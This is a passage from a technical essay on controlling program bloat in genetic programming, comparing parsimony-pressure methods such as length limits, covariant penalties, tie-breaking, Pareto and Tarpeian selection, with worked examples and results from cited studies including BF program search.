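The most direct test is to delete unused code during evolution. Ratle and Sebag cite an early finding by John Koza, a founder of genetic programming, that pruning introns (unused code) in every generation significantly reduced performance. *A Survey on Techniques of Improving Generalization Ability of Genetic Programming Solutions* (Dabhi and Chaudhary, 2012) reports that removing redundant code can cause premature convergence, where the population becomes too uniform before it has found a good solution. Both are second-hand summaries without figures, so they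 don't show how large the loss was or how widely it applies.

Deleting junk also makes random changes more destructive, because every change then hits working code. The search may do worse as a result, but a milder crossover or a lower mutation rate might restore its performance without any junk. A fair comparison would adjust crossover and mutation after pruning.

Protection may even favour short solutions, if introns aren't counted. In 1995, Nordin and Banzhaf argued that genetic programming has a built-in pressure towards short and general effective code. In a program with 20 working and 80 unused instructions, one random change hits working code 20% of the time. If ten working instructions can do the same job and the unused code stays, the figure falls to 11%. The same pressure can therefore make the whole program longer while shortening its working part.

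Removing unused code only from the copy of a program that runs can save computing time without disturbing the search. *Galop* includes this as an option. Its programs keep their introns for selection and breeding on the main processor, while the graphics processor runs versions without them. This preserves whatever protection the introns provide, though the stored programs can still grow.

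## Ways of favouring shorter programs

Ordinary crossover on its own leaves the average program length in a population unchanged, so programs grow because longer ones have more offspring. Most remedies make it harder for long programs to become parents. Researchers call such selection rules parsimony pressure, though some use the term only for a penalty subtracted from the score. The rules differ mainly in how much less correct a short program can be and still be favoured over a longer one.

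### A maximum length

The simplest method is a limit on a program's length or, for trees, on the number of levels. John Koza's version checks each child after crossover and replaces any that exceeds the limit with one of its parents. Poli, Langdon and McPhee (2008) explain in *GP Theory and its Applications* that this fills the population with programs that only just fit, because parents close to the limit often produce oversized children and so are often copied unchanged.

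The effect can be large. Suppose programs are limited to 100 instructions and crossover makes six in ten children worse than their parents. A parent with 40 instructions never produces a child over the limit, so four of its ten children are at least as good as it is. A parent with 95 instructions produces children over the limit half the time, and an exact copy of the parent replaces each one. Two of the other five children are at least as good as the parent, so seven of its ten places in the next generation go to programs at least as good as it is.

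The type of limit also affects the shape of trees. A limit on levels produces bushy trees, and a limit on size produces stringy ones. If every operation takes two inputs, a tree limited to ten levels can hold up to 1,023 nodes, while a tree limited to 1,023 nodes can have up to 512 levels.

Poli, Langdon and McPhee suggest giving a child program that exceeds the length limit a fitness of 0, or repeating the crossover with new cutting points or new parents. As a rule of thumb for setting the limit, they suggest estimating the length of the smallest possible solution and adding 50% to 200%. If the smallest solution has 40 instructions, the limit should be between 60 and 120. For a hard task, nobody knows the length of the smallest solution, and a limit below it makes success impossible.

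Other methods change crossover or mutation. Size-fair crossover removes a random branch from one parent and replaces it with a branch from the other that is not much bigger. Two trees of 15 nodes would then produce children of around 14 and 16 nodes instead of 3 and 27. Hoist mutation replaces a branch with a piece of that same branch, so the child is always smaller. In operator equalisation, which Dabhi and Chaudhary describe in their survey, the designer specifies how many programs of each length the population should contain, and the system accepts or rejects children to match. The designer therefore needs to know roughly which lengths are worth searching.

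### A charge for each instruction

A linear penalty subtracts a fixed amount for each instruction. If a program has fitness *f* and length *L*, selection uses

*f* − *cL*

where *c* is a constant called the parsimony coefficient. It works as an exchange rate, because an improvement of *x* points pays for itself only if it takes fewer than *x*/*c* extra instructions.

A length penalty that might look small can make a correct program score less than an empty one. In AI Programmer, each correct character earns 256 points, so the trimmed program for "I love all humans" earns 4,352 points for its characters. It has 209 instructions, so if the penalty *c* is above about 20.8 points per instruction, its total falls below zero, which is the score of an empty program.

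The search also has to keep the original score for its stopping rule, as Poli, Langdon and McPhee point out in a footnote. With *c* = 1, the 33-instruction program for "hi" drops from 512 points to 479. If the search compared the penalised score with the target of 512, no program would reach it.

Setting *c* is the main difficulty. The four programs from the earlier example of growth have lengths of 10, 10, 20 and 30 and fitnesses of 1, 1, 2 and 2. Their mean length is 17.5. Under roulette selection, different penalties have these effects:

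| *c* | Score of A and B (length 10) | Score of C (length 20) | Score of D (length 30) | Expected mean length next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 20.0 |
| 0.02 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 19.6 |
| 0.06 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 16.7 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | no program can be selected |

If the constant *c* is low, programs keep growing. If it is high, fitness hardly affects selection, and programs shrink until they are tiny and useless. Poli, Langdon and McPhee write that good values of *c* depend heavily on the problem, the available instructions and the other settings. Even a well-chosen constant only partly controls program length, because the relation between length and fitness changes during a run.

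### The covariant penalty

Some value of *c* between 0.02 and 0.06 keeps the mean length at 17.5. Poli and McPhee worked out how to calculate this value in every generation.

Under roulette selection, the expected change in mean length is the covariance of length and fitness divided by the mean fitness. With a penalty, selection uses *f* − *cL* in place of *f*, so the covariance becomes

Cov(*L*, *f* − *cL*) = Cov(*L*, *f*) − *c* Var(*L*)

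because the covariance of length with itself is the variance of length. The mean stays where it is if this equals zero, which gives

*c* = Cov(*L*, *f*) / Var(*L*)

In the example, the covariance is 3.75. The lengths differ from their mean by −7.5, −7.5, 2.5 and 12.5, and the average of their squares is 68.75. So *c* is 3.75/68.75, or about 0.055.

| Program | Length | Fitness | Penalised score | Chance of selection |
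|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 | 0.45 | 20.8% |
| B | 10 | 1 | 0.45 | 20.8% |
| C | 20 | 2 | 0.91 | 41.7% |
| D | 30 | 2 | 0.36 | 16.7% |

Weighting the lengths by these chances gives 17.5, as intended. But D now ranks below A and B, although its fitness is twice theirs.

This happens because *c* is also the slope of the straight line that best predicts fitness from length. After the penalty, a program does well only if it is fitter than that line predicts for its length. D, with a fitness of 2 against a predicted 2.18, falls further short than A and B, which each have a fitness of 1 against a predicted 1.09.

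The method can therefore cancel the advantage of a program that has found a better solution. Without C, the other three programs have only two different lengths, so the line passes exactly through both groups. The covariance is then 4.44 and the variance 88.9, which makes *c* 0.05 and gives all three programs a score of 0.5, even though only D has found a better solution.

A variant lets the designer choose how the mean length should change. For a mean length *μ*, a mean fitness *f̄* and a desired change *δ*, the same algebra gives

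*c* = (Cov(*L*, *f*) − *δf̄*) / (Var(*L*) − *δμ*)

For the example's mean to rise to 18, *δ* is 0.5 and *c* is exactly 0.05. Poli and McPhee used this to make populations grow in some phases of a run and shrink in others.

The formula controls only the mean length, so individual programs can still become very long. It also doesn't remove unused code present at the start, because it holds the mean length at its initial value. If shorter programs are fitter, *c* is negative and the penalty becomes a reward for length. The calculation also assumes roulette selection with no negative scores. If the search instead kept the better half of the four programs, it would keep C and either A or B, and the mean length would fall to 15.

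### A bonus that an empty program can win

Abolafia and colleagues used a bonus instead of a penalty in their runs with variable-length programs. If *R* is the reward for the output, a program's total is

*R* + 1 − *L*/*L*<sub>max</sub>

where *L*<sub>max</sub> is the greatest length allowed. This is a linear penalty with *c* = 1/*L*<sub>max</sub>, plus 1 point for everybody. They scaled the output rewards to lie roughly between −1 and 1, so the bonus for being short could be as large as the reward for a perfect output.

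An empty program prints nothing and gets a reward of 0. With a maximum length of 100, some totals are:

| Program | Reward | Length | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Partly correct, long | 0.3 | 80 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Partly correct, short | 0.3 | 20 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Correct, long | 1.0 | 80 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Correct, full length | 1.0 | 100 | 0 | 1.0 |

A program beats the empty one only if its reward is greater than the fraction of the maximum length that it uses. A correct program that uses all 100 instructions therefore only ties with the empty one. The long, partly correct program falls far short, so selection favours the empty program over it, even though it may need only a few changes to become correct.

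The trap matters most for tasks where early progress takes a lot of code. Abolafia and colleagues still found short programs for 17 tasks with this bonus, though some of the programs overfitted. Because the bonus cannot shorten a correct program if the run stops as soon as it finds one, they also changed the stopping rule to let each run continue up to 500 million programs.

### Length as a tie-breaker

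Lexicographic parsimony pressure avoids the trap by comparing two programs on fitness and using length only to break ties. The partly correct program beats the empty one by 0.3 to 0, whatever its length, and there is no *c* to choose. *Computational Complexity Analysis of Genetic Programming* (Lissovoi and Oliveto, 2019) lists this method among those that theorists study most.

Breaking ties in favour of shorter programs is safe only if the fitness function gives partial credit. Under a pass-or-fail score, nearly every program in the first generation ties at 0, so the tie-breaker favours the shortest ones and the search moves towards the empty program.

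A tie-breaker also has more effect when programs tie more often. Eight tests scored pass or fail allow only nine different totals, so ties are common. But if the task is to fit a formula to measurements, one formula might have an error of 0.3018 and another 0.3017. The second wins even if it is 40 times as long, because the search compares lengths only when scores are equal. A designer can create ties by rounding the scores, but the search then ignores small improvements that might have led to better programs.

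A tie-breaker doesn't stop growth when longer programs are fitter. Suppose the search repeatedly draws two of the four example programs at random, possibly the same one twice, and keeps the better. If it settles ties at random, the expected mean length is 21.3. If the shorter program wins ties, C beats D and the expected mean is 20.6, still well above the starting mean of 17.5.

Roulette selection never compares two programs directly, so it has no ties to break. If all scores are whole numbers, a length bonus of less than 1 point produces the same ranking as breaking ties by length. But such a bonus would have little effect on roulette selection, just as AI Programmer's 10 points for output length have little effect.

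Some searches hold only one program at a time. The basic algorithm that Lissovoi and Oliveto study mutates its program and keeps the child if it is at least as fit as the parent, so useless code can accumulate through ties. A stricter version accepts only improvements, which keeps out additions that do nothing. But it also rejects equally fit children that are shorter or that differ in a way that might have helped later. Breaking ties by length is a compromise, since it rejects an equally fit child only if the child is longer.

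### Length as a second objective

Pareto parsimony pressure treats fitness and length as separate objectives. One program dominates another if it is at least as good on both and better on at least one. In the example, C dominates D because it has the same fitness and ten fewer instructions. C does not dominate A or B, which are less fit but shorter. The search is meant to keep the programs that no other program dominates.

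With this method, the designer doesn't have to set how many points an instruction is worth. At the end, the designer gets a range of programs and can decide whether a small gain in accuracy is worth twice the length. In the version that Dabhi and Chaudhary describe, the system picks a program as a parent only if no program in a randomly chosen group dominates it.

The weakness of this method is that very short programs can survive even when they are useless. No program is shorter than an empty one, so none can dominate it, however badly it scores. The best one-instruction program cannot be dominated either, unless the empty program scores at least as well. Such programs are optimal by the definition and can fill many of the places in a population. A designer could discard programs below a minimum score, but would then have to choose the minimum.

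### Rejecting long programs at random

In the Tarpeian method, the system picks some of the longer-than-average programs at random in each generation and sets their fitness to 0, which prevents them from becoming parents. It never runs these programs, which saves computing time. If half the population is longer than average and the system rejects each of those programs with a probability of 40%, it skips a fifth of the evaluations. The method is named after the cliff in ancient Rome from which executioners threw criminals.

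In the four-program example, C and D are longer than average. If the system rejects each of them independently with probability *p*, the expected mean length in the next generation is

20 − 5*p* − 5*p*<sup>2</sup>

This equals 17.5 when *p* is about 0.37. At that setting, the system rejects both of the best programs 13% of the time, leaving only A and B as parents.

The system rejects programs without running them, so it can discard good ones along with bad ones. If the first correct program is longer than average, it has the same 37% chance of rejection as any other long program and may be lost without being tested. Dabhi and Chaudhary warn that the method becomes too aggressive when it rejects a large share. Poli (2010) applied the size equation to this method as well in *Covariant Tarpeian Method for Bloat Control in Genetic Programming*.

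### Program and errors in bits

The minimum description length principle measures a program's length and its errors in the same unit, bits, so *c* doesn't have to be picked by hand. The best program is the one with the smallest total when the bits needed to write it down are added to the bits needed to list its errors.

BF has eight instructions, so each takes 3 bits if all are encoded at the same length. Suppose a program gives 64 yes-or-no answers and gets three wrong. There are 41,664 ways to choose three cases out of 64, so specifying which three are wrong takes log<sub>2</sub> 41,664, or 15.3 bits. A change that fixes all three errors is worth making if it adds up to five instructions, which take 15 bits, but not if it adds six.

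The exchange rate between errors and instructions still depends on the designer's choices, such as the number of test cases. With 640 cases and 30 errors, the error rate is the same, but listing the errors takes about 171 bits, so fixing them all would justify more than 50 extra instructions. This is often reasonable, since more tests give more reason to believe that a complicated program has found a real pattern.

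For a single fixed text, the principle can favour an empty program, with the whole text listed as its error, over a program that prints the text. For example, "I love all humans" has 17 characters and takes 136 bits at 8 bits each, while the trimmed BF program that prints it has 209 instructions and takes 627 bits.

### Short programs that print too much

None of these rules checks what a program prints after the wanted text. Whether that extra output is penalised depends on the fitness function. If the function checks only part of the output, favouring short programs can make trailing output more likely.

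Suppose the target text is ten A's, with A numbered 1. The program `+..........` prints exactly that and has 11 instructions. The program `+[.]` has four and prints A's until the interpreter stops it. A score based only on the first ten characters gives both full marks. If full marks are worth 1 and the maximum length is 100, the length bonus raises the exact program's score to 1.89 and the endless one's to 1.96. A tie-breaker also ranks the endless program higher, and under the Pareto rule it dominates the exact one.

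The 5,000-step limit that Abolafia and colleagues set would have stopped this endless loop, but a finite loop can finish within it. When the target output is the letters A to J, the five-instruction program `+[.+]` prints 255 characters in fewer than 800 steps, while printing the ten letters one at a time takes 20 instructions.

Abolafia and colleagues deducted reward for surplus characters, which would rule out a program with 245 of them, but a length bonus can outweigh a small deduction. With a ten-letter target and a perfect reward of 1, one surplus character lowers the reward by 0.1, the same amount that the length bonus adds for saving ten instructions out of 100. A program that prints one character too many therefore scores higher than the exact program if it is at least 11 instructions shorter. To prevent this, the search has to test for exact output separately, or use length only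 to break ties in a score based on the whole output.

### Simplifying the finished program

A designer can also let programs grow and shorten the winner afterwards. Here is one simple procedure:

1. Delete one instruction and run the tests again.
2. If the score is unchanged, keep the deletion. Otherwise put the instruction back.
3. Go through the whole program in this way, and repeat until a full pass removes nothing.

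For a program of 100 instructions, each pass runs the tests at most 100 times, which is very little compared with a search that has run millions of programs. As with the search for unused code, deleting one instruction at a time misses pairs such as `><`. The backward pass for linear programs and matching branches in trees can also shorten a finished program.

Dabhi and Chaudhary note that some systems simplify programs at intervals during the search, which they associate with premature convergence. Simplifying only at the end avoids this problem because no generations follow, but the system still has to run and store the bloated programs during the search.

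The procedure can delete code that matters only for inputs outside the test set, so held-out tests should come after simplification, not before.

Ignoring unscored behaviour sometimes helps. In the "hi" program, neither bracket of the final loop affects the plain score, so the procedure can delete both and accidentally remove the trailing output. In the "hello world" program, however, deleting the loop's brackets would lose the last two wanted letters, so the procedure would put the brackets back.

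### More computing time for longer programs

Some systems reward length on purpose. *Avida* (Ofria, Bryson and Wilke, 2009) describes a software platform for experiments with digital organisms. Each organism receives processor time in proportion to the length of its genome, plus any it earns by performing tasks.

Longer genomes take longer to copy, so if all organisms got equal time, short ones would have an advantage whatever else they could do. Suppose copying takes 100 steps of preparation and 5 steps per instruction. An organism of 50 instructions then needs 350 steps and one of 100 needs 600, so the shorter one makes 12 copies in the time the longer one makes 7.

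Giving organisms time in proportion to their length reverses that advantage. The long organism gets twice as much time and makes seven copies for every six of the short one. Preparation takes the same time for both, so it uses a smaller fraction of the long organism's allowance. The extra 50 instructions increase that allowance even if they never run. Selection therefore favours organisms that carry unused code.

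*Divide settings*, a page of Avida's documentation, lists limits that work against junk code. An experimenter can require a parent to execute a minimum fraction of its instructions before it produces an offspring. With a minimum of 60%, a genome of 100 instructions can contain at most 40 that never run. But code that runs without affecting anything still counts towards the minimum.

Another setting prevents runaway changes in size by keeping each offspring, by default, between half and twice its parent's length. This limits how fast genomes can grow but not how long they can get, since ten doublings in a row would turn 50 instructions into 51,200.

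## When pressure towards short programs helps and when it hurts

Rules that favour short programs usually make programs shorter, but experiments have had mixed results on whether they help the search find a correct one. The results differ partly because in some tasks a program has to grow before it can improve, and partly because some tests are so weak that a short, wrong program can score as well as a correct one.

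### Penalties that suit some populations and ruin others

Soule, Foster and Dickinson found in *Code Growth in Genetic Programming* (1996) that deleting junk during the search doesn't stop programs from growing. Their programs grew indefinitely, whether or not the growth improved the solutions, and most of the new code did nothing. When they removed that code, the programs still grew, mostly by adding code that could have done something but never ran, such as a branch behind a condition that is always false. Of the two remedies they compared, only a penalty for length kept programs within bounds.

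In *Effects of Code Growth and Parsimony Pressure on Populations in Genetic Programming*, Soule and Foster (1998) note that penalising length often lowers average performance. They attribute the low averages to "failed" populations, which hide how well other populations perform under the penalty.

A length penalty can lower the average score even when it improves most runs. Suppose 20 runs without a penalty all reach 75 points. With the penalty, 14 of 20 runs (70%) reach 90 and six get stuck at 10, so the average falls to 66. The penalty is still the better choice for someone who has time for 20 runs and keeps the best program, but in a single run it carries a 30% risk of producing nothing useful.

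Soule and Foster also suggest using the relationship between program size and performance within a population as a warning sign, and they call it a partial indicator of whether the population will succeed. This makes sense because a length penalty works against fitness when longer programs perform better. Poli and McPhee's covariant penalty uses the same relationship to reset its strength each generation. Dabhi and Chaudhary report that tests of this penalty showed tight control over average program size, but a population can lose its best program even while its average length stays steady.

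### Four methods on six formulas

Naik and Dabhi compared four ways of controlling size on six formula-fitting problems. Each experiment used 1,000 trees, 50 generations and 40 runs, with a limit of 17 levels per tree. The methods included Tarpeian rejection, which discards some longer-than-average trees without evaluating them, and Sean Luke and Liviu Panait's 2002 double tournament, which picks winners by fitness and then chooses among them by size.

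The remaining two methods create ties in fitness on purpose, so that selection can favour the shorter program. Direct bucketing sorts the population by fitness, cuts it into equal groups, and treats all members of a group as equally fit. With 1,000 trees and 25 buckets, 40 trees tie at every rank, including the top one. Ratio bucketing puts a fixed share of the trees in the worst bucket, the same share of the remainder in the next, and so on. If the share is a half, the buckets hold 500, 250, 125 and so on, so the search ignores small fitness differences among bad programs but still uses them among good ones.

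Fitness here is 1/(1 + error), so a perfect formula scores 1. A few of the results show how much the outcome depends on the problem:

| Problem | Method | Mean fitness | Tree size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sixth-degree polynomial | Direct bucketing, 100 buckets | 0.087 | 36.0 |
| Sixth-degree polynomial | Tarpeian, rejection rate 50% | 0.022 | 25.3 |
| Formula with five variables | Direct bucketing, 100 buckets | 0.049 | 34.8 |
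| Formula with five variables | Tarpeian, rejection rate 50% | 0.047 | 13.7 |
| *x*²*y* + *xy* + *y* | Tarpeian, rejection rate 0% | 0.169 | 17.3 |
| *x*²*y* + *xy* + *y* | Tarpeian, rejection rate 50% | 0.132 | 19.4 |

On the five-variable formula, Tarpeian rejection produced trees less than half as large as bucketing did, with about 5% lower fitness. On the sixth-degree polynomial, its trees were only 30% smaller, and their fitness was a quarter of that achieved with bucketing. In the last pair, a rate of 0% means the method is switched off. Switching it on made the trees slightly larger and less fit.

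The number of buckets made little difference. On the sixth-degree polynomial, trees had 38.8 nodes with 10 buckets and 40.8 with 500, and fitness was almost the same. Naik and Dabhi report that combining the double tournament with Tarpeian rejection worked better than the double tournament alone.

The tables behind these figures give averages without any spread, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. They also appear to contain a copying error, since four pairs of Tarpeian results for the fifth problem match those for the first to the last digit.

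### Staying small without a penalty

The grammar system of Ratle and Sebag, which kept formulas short without scoring length, found the law for the spring and damper in 5 of 20 runs, while standard genetic programming never found it. If both systems were equally likely to succeed, all five successes would come from the grammar system about 2% of the time.

Besides preventing bloat, the grammar allowed only formulas with consistent physical units, which ruled out adding a force to a time, for example. The standard system had no such restriction, so it had to search a much larger space. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the gain came from keeping formulas small.

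Bloat in the standard system was mostly in the wider population, and the best formula it found was very small. Anyone who looked only at the returned program would have missed the bloat, although the large trees were still using memory and computing time. Ratle and Sebag report that the grammar system needed several orders of magnitude less memory.

Ratle and Sebag's grammar system needed a limit on derivation depth. It found the solution faster with a maximum of 30 than with 40, but they note that too small a limit would rule out the solution.

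### What the running-time proofs show

Mathematicians can prove how long very simple searches take to find a solution, with and without a length rule. Lissovoi and Oliveto survey these proofs for an algorithm that keeps a single tree. Each change inserts, deletes or replaces part of the tree, and if the old and new trees tie, the algorithm keeps the new one. A local version makes one change per round, and the general version makes a random number of changes, two on average.

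The leaves of a tree carry labels *x*<sub>1</sub> to *x<sub>n</sub>* or their opposites, written ¬*x*<sub>1</sub> to ¬*x<sub>n</sub>*, and the score depends only on the leaves, read from left to right. Two of the tasks are:

- ORDER gives a point for each label that appears before its opposite.
- MAJORITY gives a point for each label that appears at least once and at least as often as its opposite.

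The leaves *x*<sub>1</sub>, ¬*x*<sub>2</sub>, *x*<sub>2</sub>, *x*<sub>3</sub>, ¬*x*<sub>3</sub> score 2 under ORDER, because the opposite of *x*<sub>2</sub> comes first, and 3 under MAJORITY.

In the table, *T*<sub>init</sub> is the number of leaves at the start and *T*<sub>max</sub> is the largest size the tree reaches. Ignoring constant factors, O(…) gives an upper limit on how fast the expected number of rounds grows, and Θ(…) gives the exact rate. The length rule is lexicographic parsimony, which picks the shorter tree when two trees have equal fitness.

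| Task | No length rule | Shorter tree wins ties |
|---|---|---|
| ORDER | O(*n* *T*<sub>max</sub>) | Θ(*T*<sub>init</sub> + *n* log *n*) |
| MAJORITY | O(*T*<sub>init</sub> log *T*<sub>init</sub> + *n* log³ *n*) | Θ(*T*<sub>init</sub> + *n* log *n*) |

The bounds in the right-hand column look better, but that may reflect what has been proved more than how fast the searches run. Nobody has found a limit on *T*<sub>max</sub> for ORDER when the algorithm accepts ties, so the left-hand bound could be far too pessimistic. Researchers conjectured from experiments without any length rule that *T*<sub>init</sub> + *n* log *n* is also an upper limit there, for both tasks. Lissovoi and Oliveto find it surprising that bloat doesn't seem to slow the general algorithm on any of the basic problems.

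Refusing all ties is much more dangerous than breaking them by length. Suppose a tree for MAJORITY lacks only the point for *x*<sub>1</sub>, and contains three copies of ¬*x*<sub>1</sub> and no *x*<sub>1</sub>. No single insertion, deletion or replacement earns that point, so a local search that accepts only improvements is stuck. A search that prefers the shorter of two equally fit trees will delete the surplus copies one at a time, and inserting one *x*<sub>1</sub> then earns the point.

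The length rule has opposite effects on two variants of MAJORITY, and the proofs for both concern the local version of the algorithm. In +*c*-MAJORITY, a label earns its point only if it outnumbers its opposite by at least *c*. Take *c* = 2 and a tree with no copy of *x*<sub>1</sub> or its opposite. Adding one copy of *x*<sub>1</sub> makes the tree longer without raising the score, so the length rule rejects it before a second copy can be added. With the length rule, the search will almost certainly fail when the problem is large. Without it, useless copies come and go at random until some label happens to have enough of them, and the expected time is polynomial in *n*, so it doesn't grow exponentially with the size of the problem.

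In 2/3-SUPERMAJORITY, a label counts only if it appears more than twice as often as its opposite. A label that counts earns 2 − 2<sup>*b*−*a*</sup> points, where *a* is the number of copies of the label and *b* the number of copies of its opposite. With no opposites, one copy earns 1.5 points, two earn 1.75 and three earn 1.875. Each extra copy of a successful label adds a small gain, so the tree keeps growing.

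As the tree grows, labels that don't count yet become less likely to start counting. In a large tree, the search inserts copies of these labels and their opposites more often than it deletes them, so both accumulate in similar numbers. If each copy is equally likely to be the label or its opposite, three copies pass the two-to-one test 12.5% of the time, but 30 copies pass only about 2% of the time. Without a length rule, the search almost certainly leaves a fixed share of the labels permanently unscored. With the rule, it removes the copies that don't add to the score, and then a single insertion is enough to make a label count. The rule still lets the tree grow when growth improves the score.

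The results for sorting are more mixed. Researchers scored a sorting task by five measures of sortedness, such as the number of items in the right place or the length of the longest ascending sequence. A local search that accepts only improvements never finishes from some starting trees under four of the five measures. Letting shorter trees win ties fixes this for the longest ascending sequence but not for the other three. An algorithm that treats fitness and size as separate objectives, and keeps a population of trees with different trade-offs between them, finishes in polynomial time under all five.

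In that comparison, the searches without a length rule refused ties and the ones with it accepted some, so part of the difference may come from accepting ties rather than from the length rule. The failures also depend on unlucky starting trees. In experiments, the general algorithm seemed to cope with every measure except one, with and without size control.

All of these tasks leave out most of what makes evolving programs hard. The trees never run and have no inputs, so nothing corresponds to a weak test or to a program that fails on new data. Their shape hardly matters, since the score is computed from a list of the leaves. The proofs measure rounds rather than computing time, so they ignore the extra time a longer program takes to run. Most of the proofs cover a single tree with no crossover, the operation that causes bloat according to several theories. When researchers added a simple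 crossover and a step that removes redundant labels, the search solved both variants of MAJORITY efficiently with the length rule on.

### BF programs with and without a length bonus

In the main comparison by Abolafia and colleagues, length did not affect the score because every program had 100 instructions. Each method had 25 runs on each of 26 tasks, and a run ended in failure after 20 million executed programs. Most tasks had 16 scoring cases, and held-out tests brought the total to 1,000 test cases per task.

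Besides the genetic algorithm and random search, they tested a neural network that writes a program one character at a time. Policy gradient training makes the network more likely to write programs that earned high rewards. Priority queue training keeps a list of the ten best programs found so far and teaches the network to reproduce them.

| Method | Average successes in 25 runs, scoring cases | Average with held-out tests | Average programs executed |
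|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | 2.5 | 1.0 | 18.6 million |
| Genetic algorithm | 8.6 | 4.3 | 14.5 million |
| Policy gradient | 3.3 | 1.5 | 18.4 million |
| Priority queue | 13.0 | 5.7 | 12.7 million |
| Policy gradient and priority queue | 12.9 | 5.4 | 12.7 million |

For every method, half or more of the apparent successes failed on new inputs. The genetic algorithm may have done slightly worse than reported. For printing HELLO, the published table lists 12 successes for it on the scoring case and 16 with held-out tests, but the task has only one case, so the two counts should match. If 12 is correct, the algorithm's held-out average falls from 4.3 to 4.1.

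The clearest failure was on the task of removing every 1 from a list. The genetic algorithm produced 21 overfitted solutions, and all 30 solutions from the three neural methods failed the held-out tests. This task and list reversal were the only two that kept a small set of hand-made scoring cases. Having few cases was not enough to cause the failure, since all 15 of the genetic algorithm's successful solutions for list reversal also passed the held-out tests.

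The short programs came from a separate experiment, in which the combined neural method could vary a program's length and earned a bonus for brevity. Its 13-instruction solution for removing 1s is `,-[+.,-]+[,.]`. The first loop copies values until it meets a 1, which it skips, and the second loop copies everything else. Given 5, 1, 7, 1, 8, the program removes only the first 1, printing 5, 7, 1, 8 and then a 0, apparently as an end marker. If the list contains no 1, the first loop never ends. The program can therefore pass only if every scoring case contains exactly one 1, and a bonus for brevity doesn't correct that.

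Other short programs are more impressive. The search found an 11-instruction program, `,>,[.,]<.>.`, that moves the first value of a list to the end. It stores the first value in one cell, uses the next cell to copy the rest, then goes back and prints the stored value. Traced by hand, it works for any non-empty list without zeros. In the main comparison, the same neural method had passed the scoring cases for this task in all 25 runs but had never passed the held-out tests.

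In a program of 100 instructions, the leftover code may be harmless on the scoring lists but do damage on others, and a length bonus would favour removing it. But Abolafia and colleagues don't give a held-out result for the short program, and the two experiments differed in other ways. The short-program search ran only once per task, with a limit 25 times as high, and continued after finding a solution. Its training settings also put far less weight on the ten best programs and more on exploration.

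Abolafia and colleagues did not vary the length bonus alone in any run, so its separate effect is unknown. They also did not test evolution with a length bonus, because they used their genetic algorithm only to evolve programs of fixed length.

The length bonus may also do harm. Without it, the combined method passed the scoring cases for finding the middle value of a list in 22 of 25 runs. The single run with the bonus found no solution, although its limit of 500 million programs matched the combined limit of those 25 runs. With the bonus, the method also missed two other tasks it had occasionally solved before, and solved two it had not. The loss on the middle-value task matters less because all 22 earlier solutions failed the held-out tests, and with only one run per task, it could be bad luck.

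A short program can also depend heavily on its interpreter. The search found a 15-instruction program for adding two numbers, `,[+>,<<->],<.,.`. It repeatedly adds 1 to the second number and subtracts 1 from the first until the second wraps to zero. If the numbers are *a* and *b*, the result is *a* − (256 − *b*), which wraps to *a* + *b*. The first pass also moves the pointer left from the leftmost cell. This interpreter ignores that move, so the program works, but it could crash on another interpreter.

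### Length and performance on new inputs

Many researchers expect shorter programs to generalise better, because a long program has more room to memorise details of its test cases. Dabhi and Chaudhary's survey lists better generalisation among the benefits of controlling bloat, but it also reports a finding that bloat and overfitting are independent, so reducing bloat may not reduce overfitting.

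The two positions conflict less when we consider what the extra code does. Deleting code that has no effect on any input makes no difference to generalisation. But deleting code that has no effect on the scoring cases and does affect other inputs changes how the program behaves on new data. This helps if the code was random junk and hurts if it handled a real case that the tests missed.

Banzhaf and Bakurov measured how simplification changes trees evolved on five real datasets, including house prices and the strength of concrete. They did 30 runs of 100 generations, with 100 trees in each generation, training on 70% of the data and testing on the rest. They simplified only copies of the trees, and the copies did not breed.

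Exact simplification, which merges only branches with matching outputs, made the average tree two to three times smaller. Errors stayed the same apart from rounding differences in about 1% of cases, so more than half of the code in these trees did not affect their accuracy.

Approximate simplification also merges branches whose outputs are merely close. It shrank the average tree by a factor of 10 to 20 and reduced the population's average error on both training and test data, probably because many of the trees were poor enough that a cruder formula beat them. But it increased the error of the best tree in each generation, and the coarser settings wiped out almost all the progress evolution had made. In one example they left a single node. Users normally want the best program, so the improvement in the average has little practical value.

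Length is also a poor measure of the kind of complexity that leads to overfitting. The formula sin(40*x*) has four symbols and swings up and down many times as *x* goes from 0 to 1, while *x* + *x* + *x* + *x* has seven and is a straight line. Dabhi and Chaudhary describe measures based on a formula's behaviour instead. One estimates the lowest degree of polynomial that can approximate the formula, and another adds up the changes in slope along its curve. A designer who worries about wild predictions between the data points could penalise high values of these measures instead of length.

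Passing held-out tests doesn't prove that a compact formula is right, either. In most of the runs that missed the law for the spring and damper, Ratle and Sebag's system settled on

*u*(*t*) = 2*t*²(*F*/*K*) / ((*C*/*K*)² + 2*t*²)

which has no exponential in it. It fitted the training examples closely and did well on new ones too, with a nearly perfect match in three of four cases. At *t* = *C*/*K* it gives 67% of the final displacement, where the true law gives 63%. At a tenth of that time, it gives 2% where the true law gives nearly 10%. An engineer interested in the long run could use this formula safely, but one studying the first moments after loading could not.

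### Strength, timing, ties and tests

A length bonus is too strong when a program that fails a test can outscore a longer one that passes them all. With Abolafia and colleagues' bonus, a perfect reward of 1 and a maximum of 100 instructions, a program loses 0.0625 points by scoring nothing on one of 16 equally weighted cases but gains 0.07 by being seven instructions shorter. Graded scores make this easier, because a nearly correct answer loses fewer points than a missing one.

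The best strength for the length pressure may also change during a run, as Ratle and Sebag point out. Early on, a program may need spare code to build on, as the labels do in +*c*-MAJORITY. Once a program passes every test, the search can shorten it and reject any version that fails one. This is a reason to leave length out of the score until the first success, but programs may bloat before then and slow the search. Abolafia and colleagues applied the bonus from the start, so their runs don't show whether waiting is better.

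A tie-breaker has the most influence where programs often tie, and there it can help or hurt. The two variants of MAJORITY suggest a rough test. If a designer can think of a useful change that takes two steps, and the first step adds code without adding points, a strict preference for short programs may block the change.

Preferring short programs is only safe if the tests rule out the short wrong ones. Lissovoi and Oliveto describe a task where randomly chosen tests usually fail to do this, although the algorithms they discuss there use no length rule. The program must output true only if all *n* inputs are true. A program that checks only a few of the inputs will usually pass the tests, and the number it needs to check grows only with the logarithm of *n*.

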